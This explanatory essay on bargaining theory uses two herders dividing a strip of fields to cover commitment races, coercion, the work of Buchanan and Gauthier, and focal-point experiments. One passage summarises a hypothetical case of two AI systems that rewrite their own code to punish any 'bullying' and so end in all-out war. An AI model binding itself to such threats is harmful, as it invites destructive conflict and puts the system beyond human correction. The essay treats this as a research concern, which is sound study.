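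The ROSE value can give several answers to a single bargaining problem, where the coco value gives one, so the parties may still have to choose among them. Some conditional threats also work against it, and a first attempt to fix this failed. A reader raised a more basic objection. In the reader's example, a baker named Bob has already made a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away looks like destroying value to extract a payment, so the rule lets him charge her only about a cent, which is too little for an honest baker to live on. He could avoid the problem by agreeing on a price before he bakes, while he can still keep his flour.

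Whether Bob is threatening Alice or only declining to sell depends on whose loaf it is, since the payoffs are the same either way. If the loaf is his, he has the right to keep it, but not to break into her kitchen and spoil her bread. A boundary could therefore replace a threat-resistant rule, or support one by marking which harms it should discount. But the parties would have to agree on the boundary first.

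### Binding oneself before the other side does

A commitment is a step that prevents a party from changing its later action or penalizes it for doing so. Besides making threats credible, a commitment can let a party claim most of the gains from a deal by threatening only to refuse it. Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he won't pay it, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

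If the seller can find the third party, he can offer a small sum for releasing the buyer from the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. Schelling concluded that such contracts mostly move the negotiation to someone who is harder to reach. Union leaders commit themselves in a similar way when they persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less than $2 an hour, because they can then no longer call off a strike at $1.60. Such commitments usually need to rest on a principle or a round number. A vow never to accept less than $2.07½ is hard to believe unless the figure comes from a rule such as profit sharing.

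Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make an offer with these words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If the herders lived there, each with 30 fenced fields, the western herder could swear to accept no fewer than 69 fields. His neighbour would take the remaining 31, because his fallback is only 30. Now suppose people in this society bargain by letter, and an oath binds its author as soon as he signs it. Each herder may sign before the other's letter arrives. If both have claimed 69 fields, their oaths are incompatible, and each is left with his 30.

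One defence is to be out of reach. Schelling notes that a racketeer can't sell protection to someone he can't find at home, and that a negotiator whose instructions cover only one subject can't respond to threats about another. Here the protection comes from being away from home, whereas in Critch's argument the home itself protects the shopkeeper because it is safe. Being out of reach only helps if it is arranged before the other side commits itself.

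*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) cites Vincent Crawford's 1982 summary of Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle in which each party tries to convince the other that it cannot retreat. Dutta turned this into a model with many rounds. In each round, both parties announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each party can stick to its own or accept the other's offer, and a party that backs down incurs a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round.

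Because a bargainer loses something by backing down, he may concede to a moderate demand but hold out against a harsh one. Suppose the fallbacks are zero, and a herder who backs down loses the value of one extra field for every field he concedes. The eastern herder has asked for 50 fields. If his neighbour asks for 60, the demands overlap by 10, and conceding brings the eastern herder 40 − 10 = 30. If his neighbour asks for 80, the demands overlap by 30, and conceding brings him 20 − 30 = −10, which is worse than his fallback, so he holds out.

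In Dutta's model, the parties always end up dividing the whole sum, though sometimes after a delay. If they also drop any plan when another would leave both better off, they agree at once. As the penalty for backing down grows very large, only one division remains possible, and it depends on the parties' patience and on how their penalties compare. So two people who can commit themselves need not end in deadlock. But a commitment in this model binds for only one round, and after a failure both can start again, which the crossing letters don't allow.

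In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about lasting commitments. He considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is now the better choice, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it has to react to the other's commitments. "Before" refers to what each has learned, so an agent that commits without knowing of the other's commitment can't be swayed by it, even if the other committed a year ago.

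In a commitment race, both agents would gain if they learned more about the world and each other before committing, but each does better on its own by committing quickly. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than Nash's solution gives as bullying, and the other any demand for more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives. When they meet years later, they end up in all-out war.

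The two herders may be fighting over little, as on the strip with a cliff after field 52. Nash's rule gives the western herder 50 fields there, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives the eastern herder 52.5. If each has sworn to fight for the share his favoured rule gives him, they fight over 2.5 fields, and each loses the value of 10 fields by fighting.

Brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, and Kokotajlo considers whether this should reassure us about AI. He thinks an AI system could bind itself more easily than a person can, by changing its own code, and that reputation might restrain it less. But he does not present disaster as the default outcome, and he says he isn't certain the problem is big.

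### Whether boundaries end the race

A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, credited Critch with suggesting that boundaries might resolve commitment races because they provide natural fallbacks. When asked for a source, the commenter recalled the passage about people being able to go home. That passage is about constant disagreement points and doesn't mention commitment races, so the suggestion needs its own argument.

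A good fence protects a herder against one kind of commitment, a neighbour's sworn promise to raid him. The herder can ignore the promise, so the neighbour gains nothing by making it. This works only if the fence is in place before either of them commits himself, both agree on where it runs, and it stops the harms that matter. Two herders who swear to defend different fences are no better off than Kokotajlo's two AI systems.

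Fences don't work against commitments about the gains from a deal, but they limit what a party can win by making them. The oath to accept no fewer than 69 fields left the eastern herder's 30 fields untouched. Without fences, if both herders would raid after a breakdown, each would have a fallback of 5 fields, and the first to commit himself could demand 94.

Safer fallbacks can even make people more willing to commit. Suppose each of two herders must either swear to accept no fewer than 60 fields or wait, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, they get 50 each. If only one swears, he gets 60 and his neighbour gets 40. If both swear, the talks fail, and with good fences each has 30. Swearing and waiting both average 45 fields when the neighbour swears half the time, so there is an equilibrium in which each herder swears half the time. The talks then fail a quarter of the time.

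If a clash would instead lead to raids and leave each with 5, each herder swears only 22 percent of the time in the corresponding equilibrium. They clash about once in 20 attempts and average 47.8. The fences make breakdowns milder but more frequent, and in this example the herders do slightly worse with them. There are also equilibria in which one herder always swears and the other always gives way, so they never clash. But with identical fences, neither herder has a reason to expect to be the one who gives way.

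Other remedies try to change how the parties commit. In one proposed protocol, every commitment stays provisional for a fixed time, after which its maker can confirm or withdraw it based on what the others have done. This can start new races over the confirmations. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by declining to simulate the other party until it had committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. That left a more modest claim, that if both sides commit and their demands overlap a little, the method could keep the overlap from leading to disaster.

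A party can also respond to excessive demands in a way that makes them unprofitable without always refusing them. In the example with the cliff, the eastern herder thinks his neighbour should get 47.5 fields, and his neighbour asks for 50. If he accepts with probability 0.75 and fights otherwise, his neighbour averages

0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 40 = 47.5,

and has gained nothing by asking for more. The smaller the disagreement, the more often he can accept. There is still a one-in-four chance of a fight over 2.5 fields, which is a high price, though lower than the certain fight that follows when both have sworn to resist. Boundaries are useful here, because the eastern herder can only work out the right probability if he knows his neighbour's fallback.

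The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have suggested a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off as before, however the original bargaining would have gone. For example, the herders might agree that if they ever clash, they will skip the raids and return to their 30 fields each. They can agree to this without deciding who deserves the larger share.

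This resembles building a fence, but to be "safe" it requires the herders to keep bargaining as though a clash still meant raids. If they do, each still swears only 22 percent of the time, a clash does less harm, and the average rises from 47.8 to 49. If they take advantage of the milder outcome and swear half of the time, the average is back at 45. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarises work in which DiGiovanni and colleagues find that agents have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic breakdowns if they are sufficiently transparent to each other. The herders can't inspect each other's reasoning, so each may suspect that the other has begun to bargain harder.

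## Starting points set by strength and starting points set by rights

Two herders who agree on a boundary must still keep to it years later, when the pressure that made one of them accept it may be gone. Two social contract theorists, the economist James Buchanan and the philosopher David Gauthier, disagreed about which starting point makes an agreement last. Buchanan thought that people bargain over rights from whatever each can hold by force. Gauthier thought that people have no reason to keep terms won only by force, so the parties must set aside the gains from coercion before they bargain. He called the starting point the "initial bargaining position". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the same idea as the no-agreement position in bargaining theory, which gives the disagreement point.

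### What each can hold by force

Buchanan (1975), in *The Limits of Liberty*, insisted on starting "from where we are" and wanted to explain rights without assuming that people are equal or care about fairness. His example has two people, no law, and one scarce good, which each receives in a fixed amount. Each puts effort into taking the other's share and guarding his own, and stops when more effort would not be worth the gain. Buchanan calls the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. Nobody has agreed to it, so it contains no rights, but neither person can gain by changing his behaviour alone, and each can predict roughly what he will end up with.

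Suppose the herders raid and guard every season instead of risking a single fight. Each unit of effort leaves a herder worse off by the value of one field. Each herder holds a share of the strip equal to his share of the total effort, but the western herder is much stronger, so each unit of his effort counts as four. Both stop at 16 units, because one more unit would win either herder slightly less than one more field. The western herder's effort counts as 64 against 16, which gives him 80 of the 100 fields. After subtracting their effort, the western herder is left with the value of 64 fields and the eastern herder with the value of 4.

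Both herders can see that raiding and guarding are wasteful, and that they would save 32 between them by agreeing to stop. If they split this saving equally, they end up with 80 and 20, so the agreed line runs after field 80, where the fighting had put it. The eastern herder is five times better off than before, but he has still agreed to give up four fifths of the strip.

In *Constitutional Contract*, a later chapter of the book, Buchanan thinks the parties may well settle on the rule that each keeps what he produces if both prefer it to the natural distribution, because the rule is simple and familiar to both. But a poor producer may do better by stealing. Suppose the eastern herder could make 10 by his own work and 15, net of the effort, by taking from his neighbour. He will reject the rule unless his neighbour also hands over something worth more than 5. If the difference in strength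 is very large, Buchanan expects something like a contract of slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than bare subsistence.

Such agreements also have to hold when the parties are tempted to cheat. In Buchanan's numerical example, person A is the stronger, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B respects the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A respects the agreement | 19, 7 | 3, 11 |
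| A breaks it | 22, 1 | 9, 2 |

A gains 3 by cheating if B does nothing about it, and B gains 4 in the same way. But B would rather retaliate, since that raises his payoff from 1 to 2, and A would then have 9 instead of the 19 he started with. B has the same reason not to cheat. Buchanan thinks this can keep two people to their agreement. In a large group, one person's cheating has little effect on how others behave, so the members need an outside enforcer, much as two boys playing marbles might appoint a referee.

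The natural distribution therefore still matters after the agreement is made. *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter, considers people who inherit an agreement they never made. Buchanan expects them to respect it more readily if it gives them about what they could get by renegotiating. If it gives them much less, the community has to spend more on enforcement or change the terms. In his example, A and B would have 10 and 2 without law, and they agree on 15 and 7. If A later thought that a struggle would leave them equal, he might accept 13 and 9 to make his position safer.

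### The masters who freed their slaves

Gauthier rejected this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), partly through a parable. Masters hold slaves by force, which is expensive for the masters and painful for the slaves. Both sides would seem to gain if the masters gave up coercion and the slaves served them voluntarily, on somewhat better terms. The two sides make this bargain and the masters free the slaves, who then stop serving them.

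An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. A slave produces 70 a year, of which his master takes 60 and spends 20 on overseers, leaving 40. The slave keeps 10, but the beatings do him harm equivalent to losing 4, which leaves him with 6. Without overseers or beatings, there would be 24 more to share, and an equal split of this gain would give the master 52 and the slave 18. The slave would accept 18 because his alternative is 6, but once he is free and the overseers have left, he can farm for himself and keep all 70.

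Gauthier's argument for removing the gains from coercion runs roughly as follows.

1. People accept terms that are better than their fallbacks, but they decide whether to keep those terms later, when their fallbacks may have changed.
2. Enforcement is costly, so cooperation works best when people comply willingly.
3. A person who willingly complies with any terms better than her fallback encourages others to damage that fallback first. She does better to comply willingly only with terms that are close to fair.
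4. Bargaining produces fair terms only if it starts from a fair position. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's version, that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".
5. A position that one party reached by coercing the other is not fair.

It follows that people who want others to comply willingly have to remove the gains from coercion before they bargain.

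The parable depends heavily on the masters' decision to dismiss all the overseers. If a master keeps a few in reserve, a slave who thinks of leaving again has to compare 18 under the bargain with 6 under the overseers. The reserve is worth paying for as long as it costs less than 12 a year, because the master then still has more than the 40 he had before the bargain. It also has to act quickly, since one year of freedom would gain the slave 52, enough to make up for more than four years back under the overseers. Buchanan's two people keep their agreement for a similar reason, because each can return to fighting if the other cheats. He and Gauthier are therefore describing different situations. Terms won by force can last a long time if that force remains available, but they probably won't if the agreement itself removes it.

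Gauthier could reply that slaves who obey because of a reserve are not complying willingly, and that under fair terms the master would no longer need the reserve. But the master would give up 52 to save less than 12, and so would be worse off.

Terms won by a threat can also outlast the threat if the agreement creates something that both parties want. The fenced herders, for example, needed a deal to use the 40 idle fields between them, and the threat of a raid moved their line from 50 to 57.5. If the western herder later loses the ability to raid, his neighbour still prefers 42.5 fields to the 30 he would have with no agreement. The neighbour has no reason to end the agreement, though he has a reason to ask for new talks, where he could hope for 50. The freed slave is in a different position because his former master offers him nothing that he can't get by himself.

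### What the proviso forbids

Gauthier removes the gains from coercion with a rule he calls the proviso, adapted from John Locke's condition that a person who takes something from the common stock must leave "enough and as good" for others. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth, 1988) identifies his clearest statement of it as the rule that nobody may better his own situation "through interaction which worsens the situation of another". Both parts of the test use the no-interaction baseline. One person worsens another's situation if the other would be better off without him, and he betters his own through the interaction if he is better off than he would be without the other.

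A slave owner normally fails both parts, because he benefits from having slaves and makes them worse off than they would be without him. A fisherman who dumps waste in a river and kills the fish downstream fails only one. He harms the person who fishes there but gains nothing from that person's presence, since he would dump the same waste if he were alone. Gauthier accepts that the proviso permits the dumping.

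On the herders' strip, the proviso by itself permits even more. Each herder would have all 100 fields if the other did not exist. The western herder can therefore drive his neighbour away and take the whole strip without breaking the proviso, because he is no better off than he would be alone. He would break it by taking his neighbour's cheese, because without the neighbour there would be no cheese to take. The proviso therefore protects people's work and what they make much better than it protects their claims to unused land, and it does little to settle where a line across such land should run.

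Hubin and Lambeth find the proviso too weak in other respects. It lets a person worsen another's situation if this is necessary to avoid worsening his own, even if he does great harm to avoid a slight loss. They also imagine an area with two cruel slave owners. If the less cruel one did not exist, his slaves would belong to the other and suffer more. He has therefore not worsened their situation compared with his absence, so he does not violate the proviso. They also find the proviso too strict in some cases. A bounty hunter who brings in a wrongdoer for punishment gains from the encounter and leaves the wrongdoer worse off, but he seems to do nothing wrong.

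### Telling a threat from an offer

Any attempt to remove the gains from coercion, not just Gauthier's, faces these difficulties because it needs a way to recognise coercion. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick compared the consequences of a person's action after a proposal has been made with its consequences in the normal and expected course of events. If the proposal makes the consequences worse, it is a threat. "Pay me or I'll break your windows" is a threat because a shopkeeper who doesn't pay would normally expect her windows to stay whole.

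A lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), sets out the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the expected course of events as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which leaves the proposer's own contribution out of the comparison.

Nozick's hard case is a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day, the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a task. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave expects, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat or own him. Nozick judges the proposal against whichever of these two courses of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

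Subtracting the owner seems to give the same answer if nobody would replace him, since there would then be no beating. But if Hubin and Lambeth's crueller owner is waiting to take over, the slave would be worse off without his present owner, and the proposal looks like an offer again.

The herders could have the same argument. Suppose the western herder has raided his neighbour every autumn for ten years, and now asks for 5 fields in return for staying at home. He can call this an offer because it improves on what his neighbour has come to expect, while his neighbour can call it a threat on the grounds that he has a right to peace. They may agree about the history and every payoff, and still disagree about whether the 5 fields are a gain from coercion. To settle this, they need a baseline. A shared belief about rights would supply one, but the bargaining was supposed to determine what their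 rights are.

Some philosophers have tried to define coercion without referring to rights. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argued that coercion is not an essentially moral concept. If he is right, the herders could look for a baseline in facts about what each would have done or preferred. They would still need a baseline. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* describes one as typical of the accounts that followed Nozick's and explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes.

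### Whether the strong would accept the proviso

Gauthier wanted to give a purely self-interested person a reason to accept the proviso. His reason depends on how other people are disposed to comply. A broadly compliant person goes along with any arrangement that leaves her better off than no arrangement, while a narrowly compliant person cooperates willingly only when the terms are close to fair. If the western herder's neighbours are broadly compliant, he gains by raiding them first and bargaining afterwards. If they are narrowly compliant, he may lose their cooperation by raiding them, so he does better to leave them alone.

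The legal philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that this reasoning depends on what people expect others to do. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) defends Gauthier with an amended definition of narrow compliance. But even with a clear definition, the slave in the example could in practice refuse any terms that did not start from his freedom. An agreement would then give his master nothing, while continuing as before would give him 40, so the master would keep the overseers and the slave would have 6 instead of 18. The master could equally refuse any terms that did start from the slave's freedom. Neither refusal is obviously more rational than the other, and if both refuse, the existing arrangement continues.

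Gauthier allowed for cases like this, since he thought that a weaker party might sensibly acquiesce in unfair terms without being disposed to keep them willingly. He also conceded that his argument assumes a kind of equality between the parties that a large difference in technology would remove. The proviso is therefore least secure where the difference in strength is greatest and the weaker party most needs it.

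The weakest parties do badly under both theories. In Buchanan's, what they get depends on how much trouble they can cause. If each unit of the western herder's effort counted as 99 instead of four, the natural distribution and an equal split of the savings would put the line after field 99. In Gauthier's, a self-interested person has reason to accept the proviso only towards people with whom he expects to cooperate profitably. Suppose the western herder could gain 3 a year by trading with his neighbour, or 10 a year by seizing the neighbour's animals and driving him out. He would gain more by raiding, even if it ended all trade between them.

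The western herder might have agreed to a rule against this behind the veil of ignorance, since he could have turned out to be the neighbour. Critch uses this idea, from the philosopher John Rawls, as a test. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, so a neighbour who can neither resist nor offer anything worth having would need someone stronger to protect him, or a western herder who cared what happened to him.

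## Why parties settle on a prominent line

The herders' fallbacks leave 19 lines that both prefer to a fight, but the two may not share a theory of bargaining or rights that they could use to choose one. Schelling proposed that parties in this position look for a line that stands out. He started with puzzles in which people have no conflict over the answer and only need to give the same one.

### Guessing alike

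A man and his wife lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. He can't simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she expects him to go, and she knows he is reasoning the same way about her. They need a place that each can count on the other to find obvious.

Schelling put similar puzzles to informal groups of about 40 people. When they had to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. When they had to meet someone in New York City without having arranged a place or time, most chose Grand Central Station and nearly all chose noon. When they had to write the same positive number as everyone else, two fifths wrote 1, which is unique in being the first number, whereas favourite numbers vary from person to person.

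An option is easier to settle on if it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads all chose different ones. On a map with many houses and one crossroads, most people chose the crossroads. Two streams across the herders' strip might therefore be less useful than one.

The economists Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden later ran controlled versions of these puzzles. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, reports that two people picked at random would have given the same answer 80 percent of the time for a car manufacturer, 79 percent for a mountain and 51 percent for a year. People matched much less often when they had no reason to try. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) explains the difference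 with an example. Many people who were only asked to name a year gave their birth year, but most of those who wanted to match a partner gave the current year, so a focal point is not just whatever comes to mind first.

It is harder to explain why a rational person should choose the option that stands out. Gauthier tried in 1975, with a story about two people who want to meet at one of two London stations, Marylebone or St Pancras. One is coming from Leicester, and more trains from Leicester go to St Pancras, so St Pancras stands out. Gauthier argued that each person can either seek the station that stands out or ignore the difference and pick at random. If both seek it, they are sure to meet, and otherwise they meet only half the time. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that they could also both avoid the station that stands out. They would then be sure to meet at Marylebone, so Gauthier's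 reasoning doesn't favour St Pancras.

Gilbert's objection is strong when there are only two options, but much weaker on a long strip. Two herders who both stop at the only stream settle on the same line, but avoiding it would still leave them 18 others to choose from.

Michael Bacharach built a theory on this kind of difference. Janssen illustrates it with ten wooden blocks, from which two people must pick the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red blocks has a wavy grain that a careless person might miss. If both people pick a yellow block, they match half the time. Picking the wavy block works only if the other person has also noticed the grain, so it is the better choice if the chance of that is above one half. A faint change in the soil on the strip could likewise be unique but useless as a border, because a herder who sees it can't be sure that his neighbour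 has.

### A stream after field 57

Schelling then changed the puzzles so that the players wanted different answers. In one, if both players chose heads, player A received $3 and player B received $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. Most players still chose heads (16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's), even though it paid the B's less. If every player had chosen the answer that offered them $3, no pair would have matched and nobody would have received anything.

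The result was clearer in the puzzle about the two commanders, whose map had a river on it. Fourteen people on each side, about two thirds, drew their line exactly along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairs of opponents among them matched. The map also had roads, but too many for a commander to guess which one his enemy would choose.

Suppose a stream crosses the herders' strip after field 57. It would leave the eastern herder with 43 fields, only 3 more than he expects from a fight. Suppose also that each herder must decide where to stop without another word, and that they fight unless they choose the same line. The eastern herder thinks there is an even chance that his neighbour will stop at the stream. Otherwise, his neighbour is equally likely to choose any of the other 18 lines that both prefer to fighting. If the eastern herder stops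 at the stream, he expects

40 + ½ × 3 = 41.5.

The best line for him would be after field 41, which would give him 59 fields. But his neighbour has only one chance in 36 of choosing it, so if he aims for it he expects

40 + 1/36 × 19, or about 40.5.

He does better to accept the stream as the boundary, even though only two of the 19 lines would leave him with less. Under these assumptions, he should accept it whenever he thinks the chance that his neighbour will stop there is above 26 percent.

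The strip also has a middle, which both herders can find by counting to 50. Suppose the eastern herder is sure that his neighbour will choose either the stream or the middle, and gives the stream a probability of *q*. Stopping at the stream is worth 40 + 3*q* to him, and stopping in the middle is worth 40 + 10(1 − *q*). The stream is now the better choice for him only if *q* is above 10/13, or about 77 percent. The western herder has much more to gain from the stream, and would choose it if he thought his neighbour had a 37 percent chance of doing so.

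The party who loses by a prominent line needs to be much more confident in it than the party who gains, and one good rival line can be enough to undermine it. The confidence needed falls as the losses from fighting rise. If each herder lost the equivalent of 25 fields in a fight instead of 10, the eastern herder would accept the stream at 58 percent confidence instead of 77.

### Talking until the last moment

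Schelling thought that prominence also influences negotiations, even when the parties can talk through their options. A car salesman who quotes a lowest price of $2,507.63, for example, invites the customer to ask for $2,500. During the Second World War, governments considered many formulas for funding a relief agency and settled on 1 percent of each country's national product. Schelling admitted that the United States had favoured this figure from the start, so American power may explain the choice just as well as the round number does.

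He also argued that talk should not make much difference when there is a fixed deadline. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a survey of the evidence, sets out the argument. Suppose the herders must settle by sunset, and will fight if they haven't. Just before sunset, there is no time to answer an offer, so each has to make a last choice in silence. If both expect that choice to lead them to the stream, the western herder has no reason to accept the middle at noon. He can wait, and his neighbour knows it. They therefore settle on the stream, as they would have done without talking.

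The argument is weakest where it assumes that talk doesn't change the final choice. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two players had to pick the same one of five letters, and each knew only his own prizes. One player proposed the letter R before the organiser cut off communication. Five of the eight people who had proposed R then chose it, as did eight of the nine who had received the proposal. An offer can therefore create a focal point. If the eastern herder proposes the middle often enough during the day, it may be the more obvious choice by sunset.

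Talk can also fail because nobody believes it. In an example from *The Prototypical Negotiation Game*, two friends in New York have phones and want to meet halfway between them. Each lies about where he is to shorten his own walk, and expects the other to lie too. They learn nothing by talking, so they fall back on a landmark they both know. The essay gives the Empire State Building as the usual choice, while Schelling's respondents in Connecticut chose Grand Central. The herders already know each other's payoffs, so neither can gain by lying about those. But each can still claim that he will never stop short of his favourite line, and the other has no good reason to believe him.

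### Ten cents and two skyscrapers' worth of trouble

Schelling's puzzles were informal and didn't establish how far players' interests can conflict before a focal point stops working. The economists Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one set of games, two players each chose X or Y and were paid only if their choices matched. When a match on either option paid each player $5, 76 percent chose X, so two players picked at random would have matched 64 percent of the time.

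The experimenters then made one option pay $5 to the first player and $5.10 to the second, and the other option pay the reverse. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 percent, below the 50 percent that players would get by tossing coins. It was 46 percent when the larger payment was $6 and 47 percent when it was $10. In a later experiment, Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen tripled the payments. Players chose the prominent option more often when they had the same interests, but not when their interests were opposed.

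This is a serious problem for Schelling's account, because a difference of ten cents is trivial and the players had nothing to gain from a mismatch. But choosing between X and Y is not much like dividing land. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game that is closer to it. Two players each have a base on opposite sides of a grid, and discs worth money lie between them. Each player silently claims one or more discs. If they claim any disc in common, both get nothing. Otherwise, each keeps what he claimed. The rules are the same wherever the discs lie.

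The experimenters could place two discs on the grid so that one was near each base, or so that each disc was equally far from both bases. The table gives pairs' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available.

| Values of the two discs | Neither disc closer to either player | One disc near each player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46.7 | 84.4 |
| 6 and 5 | 48.6 | 64.8 |
| 8 and 3 | 45.7 | 51.4 |
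| 10 and 1 | 35.0 | 36.9 |

When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of the players on each side claimed the disc near them, so many people settled for the less valuable disc because it was nearer. Nearness still helped a little at 8 and 3, but at 10 and 1 the difference was not statistically significant. Nearness also helped when there were four or eight discs, and players could then reduce the risk of a clash by leaving some of the middle discs unclaimed. Two cautious herders might likewise leave a few fields between them unused.

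The trouble at higher stakes could come from envy or from the conflict itself. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated the two with a game about a married couple meeting for pizza at one of two restaurants. The wife likes pizza more than her husband does, so she enjoys the evening more wherever they meet, but neither of them prefers one restaurant to the other. Players of this game agreed less often than players with equal payoffs, but more often than players whose interests were opposed, even when one received 17 and the other 4. Inequality therefore makes agreement less likely, but conflict over which outcome to choose reduces it more.

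Nearness had little effect even when players couldn't see who was favoured. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) told players only their own payoffs. The players still paid attention to those payoffs, although doing so could not help them coordinate. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng found that pairs of people making each decision together chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small.

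### Ninety seconds of offers

*Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) tested Schelling's claim about talk by giving players of the disc game 90 seconds to see and answer each other's claims. Only the final claims counted. Players rarely left any money undivided, and among the divisions that used all of it, they tended to choose one that was as equal as possible. The positions of the discs mattered mainly when several divisions used the same amount of money and were equally equal, and then influenced who received the larger share. In one unbalanced game, the player the layout favoured earned on average 10 percent more than the other over 72 matches.

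According to the American Economic Association, many matches turned into a standoff over the most valuable disc, which lasted until one player gave way just before time ran out. This supports Schelling's view that talks can come down to a last choice that nobody has time to discuss. But talking made equality more important and position less so, which doesn't support his view that the same prominent outcome will win whether or not people can talk.

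The herders can divide 100 equal fields in half without wasting any. On this evidence, they would probably talk, agree on a border after field 50, and ignore the stream. The stream should matter more if they can't divide the fields equally. Suppose old walls crossed the strip after fields 43 and 57, and the border had to follow one of them. Either wall would split the whole strip 57 to 43, so the stream could determine which herder got the larger part.

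### Colours on a battlefield

Claiming discs is very different from taking and holding ground. Li, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping for War and Peace*, had people play a land-war game on a battlefield whose colours had nothing to do with the rules. When both players saw the same groups of colours, they fought fewer wars and became richer. The colours did not help when each player saw a different grouping, as Bacharach's theory would predict, or when the experimenters changed the rules that make ground wars destructive. This second result fits the herders' arithmetic, in which the eastern herder accepts the stream more readily if fighting causes heavy losses.

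A longer territorial game, published in 2025, was even closer to the herders' problem. Two opponents played repeatedly, sending out troops on a two-dimensional board to enlarge their territories. The fighting did not decrease with experience, although simpler games had suggested it would. On some boards, the experimenters coloured the two halves differently, creating what they called a "territorial Gestalt", a pattern that people see as two whole territories. The colours did not affect payoffs.

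When the board was coloured, players fought fewer direct battles and used their troops more defensively. Opponents were also able to settle their conflicts exactly along the colour line.

The players produced these effects by moving troops instead of choosing labels. But the colour line divided the board into equal halves, so the experiment does not separate the effect of prominence from that of equality. The middle might have attracted the players without any colours, and the colours may only have made it easier to see. Moving the colour line so that one player had 57 percent of the board would be more informative. If borders still followed the colours, equality would be an unlikely explanation.

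### Best replies and shared rules

Researchers have two main explanations for how people find focal points. In level-k models, each player imagines an opponent who thinks one step less than he does, and chooses the best reply. A level-0 player does not think about the other player. Suppose that 52 percent of the time he picks the option that pays him more. A level-1 player expects such an opponent, and can either insist on his own favourite option or give way. The table shows his expected payoff from each choice in the games that Crawford and colleagues used.

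| Larger payment | Insisting | Giving way |
|---|---|---|
| $5.10 | 0.48 × 5.10 = $2.45 | 0.52 × 5 = $2.60 |
| $6 | 0.48 × 6 = $2.88 | 0.52 × 5 = $2.60 |
| $10 | 0.48 × 10 = $4.80 | 0.52 × 5 = $2.60 |

Two players at level 1 both give way when the difference is ten cents and both insist when it is larger, so they fail to match in both cases. Real groups contain people at different levels, so not every pair fails, but the results resembled this pattern. When the larger payoff was $5.10, players who earned more from X chose it less often than the others did. When it was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more. Crawford and colleagues took patterns like these as evidence of level-k thinking.

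The other explanation is team reasoning. A person who reasons this way asks which rule would work best for both players if both followed it, and then does his part. The eastern herder might see that both would do better under the rule "stop at the stream" than by guessing, and stop there without estimating what his neighbour will do. Team reasoning does not easily explain the ten-cent result, since "choose X" remained a good rule for both players. It better explains the result with the discs worth 6 and 5, where most people followed a rule about nearness even when it cost them a little. Level-k might also explain that result, if players at level 0 are drawn to whatever is near them.

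To tell the explanations apart, researchers need a game in which seeking the best reply and following the best shared rule lead to different choices. Isoni and colleagues (2025) used a version of the disc game in which claiming every disc was dominant: no other claim could do better, whatever the other player did. A player looking for a best reply should therefore claim every disc, while a player who reasons as part of a team should claim one of the shares closest to equal.

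Between 35 and 63 percent of players claimed everything, depending on the game, and a majority did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one of the nearly equal shares, and they preferred discs near themselves. This is evidence that many people use team reasoning and many do not. Some players also declined an advantage that the layout gave them, which neither explanation obviously predicts. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng note that people may reason differently in different games, and that researchers disagree about which way of thinking comes more naturally.

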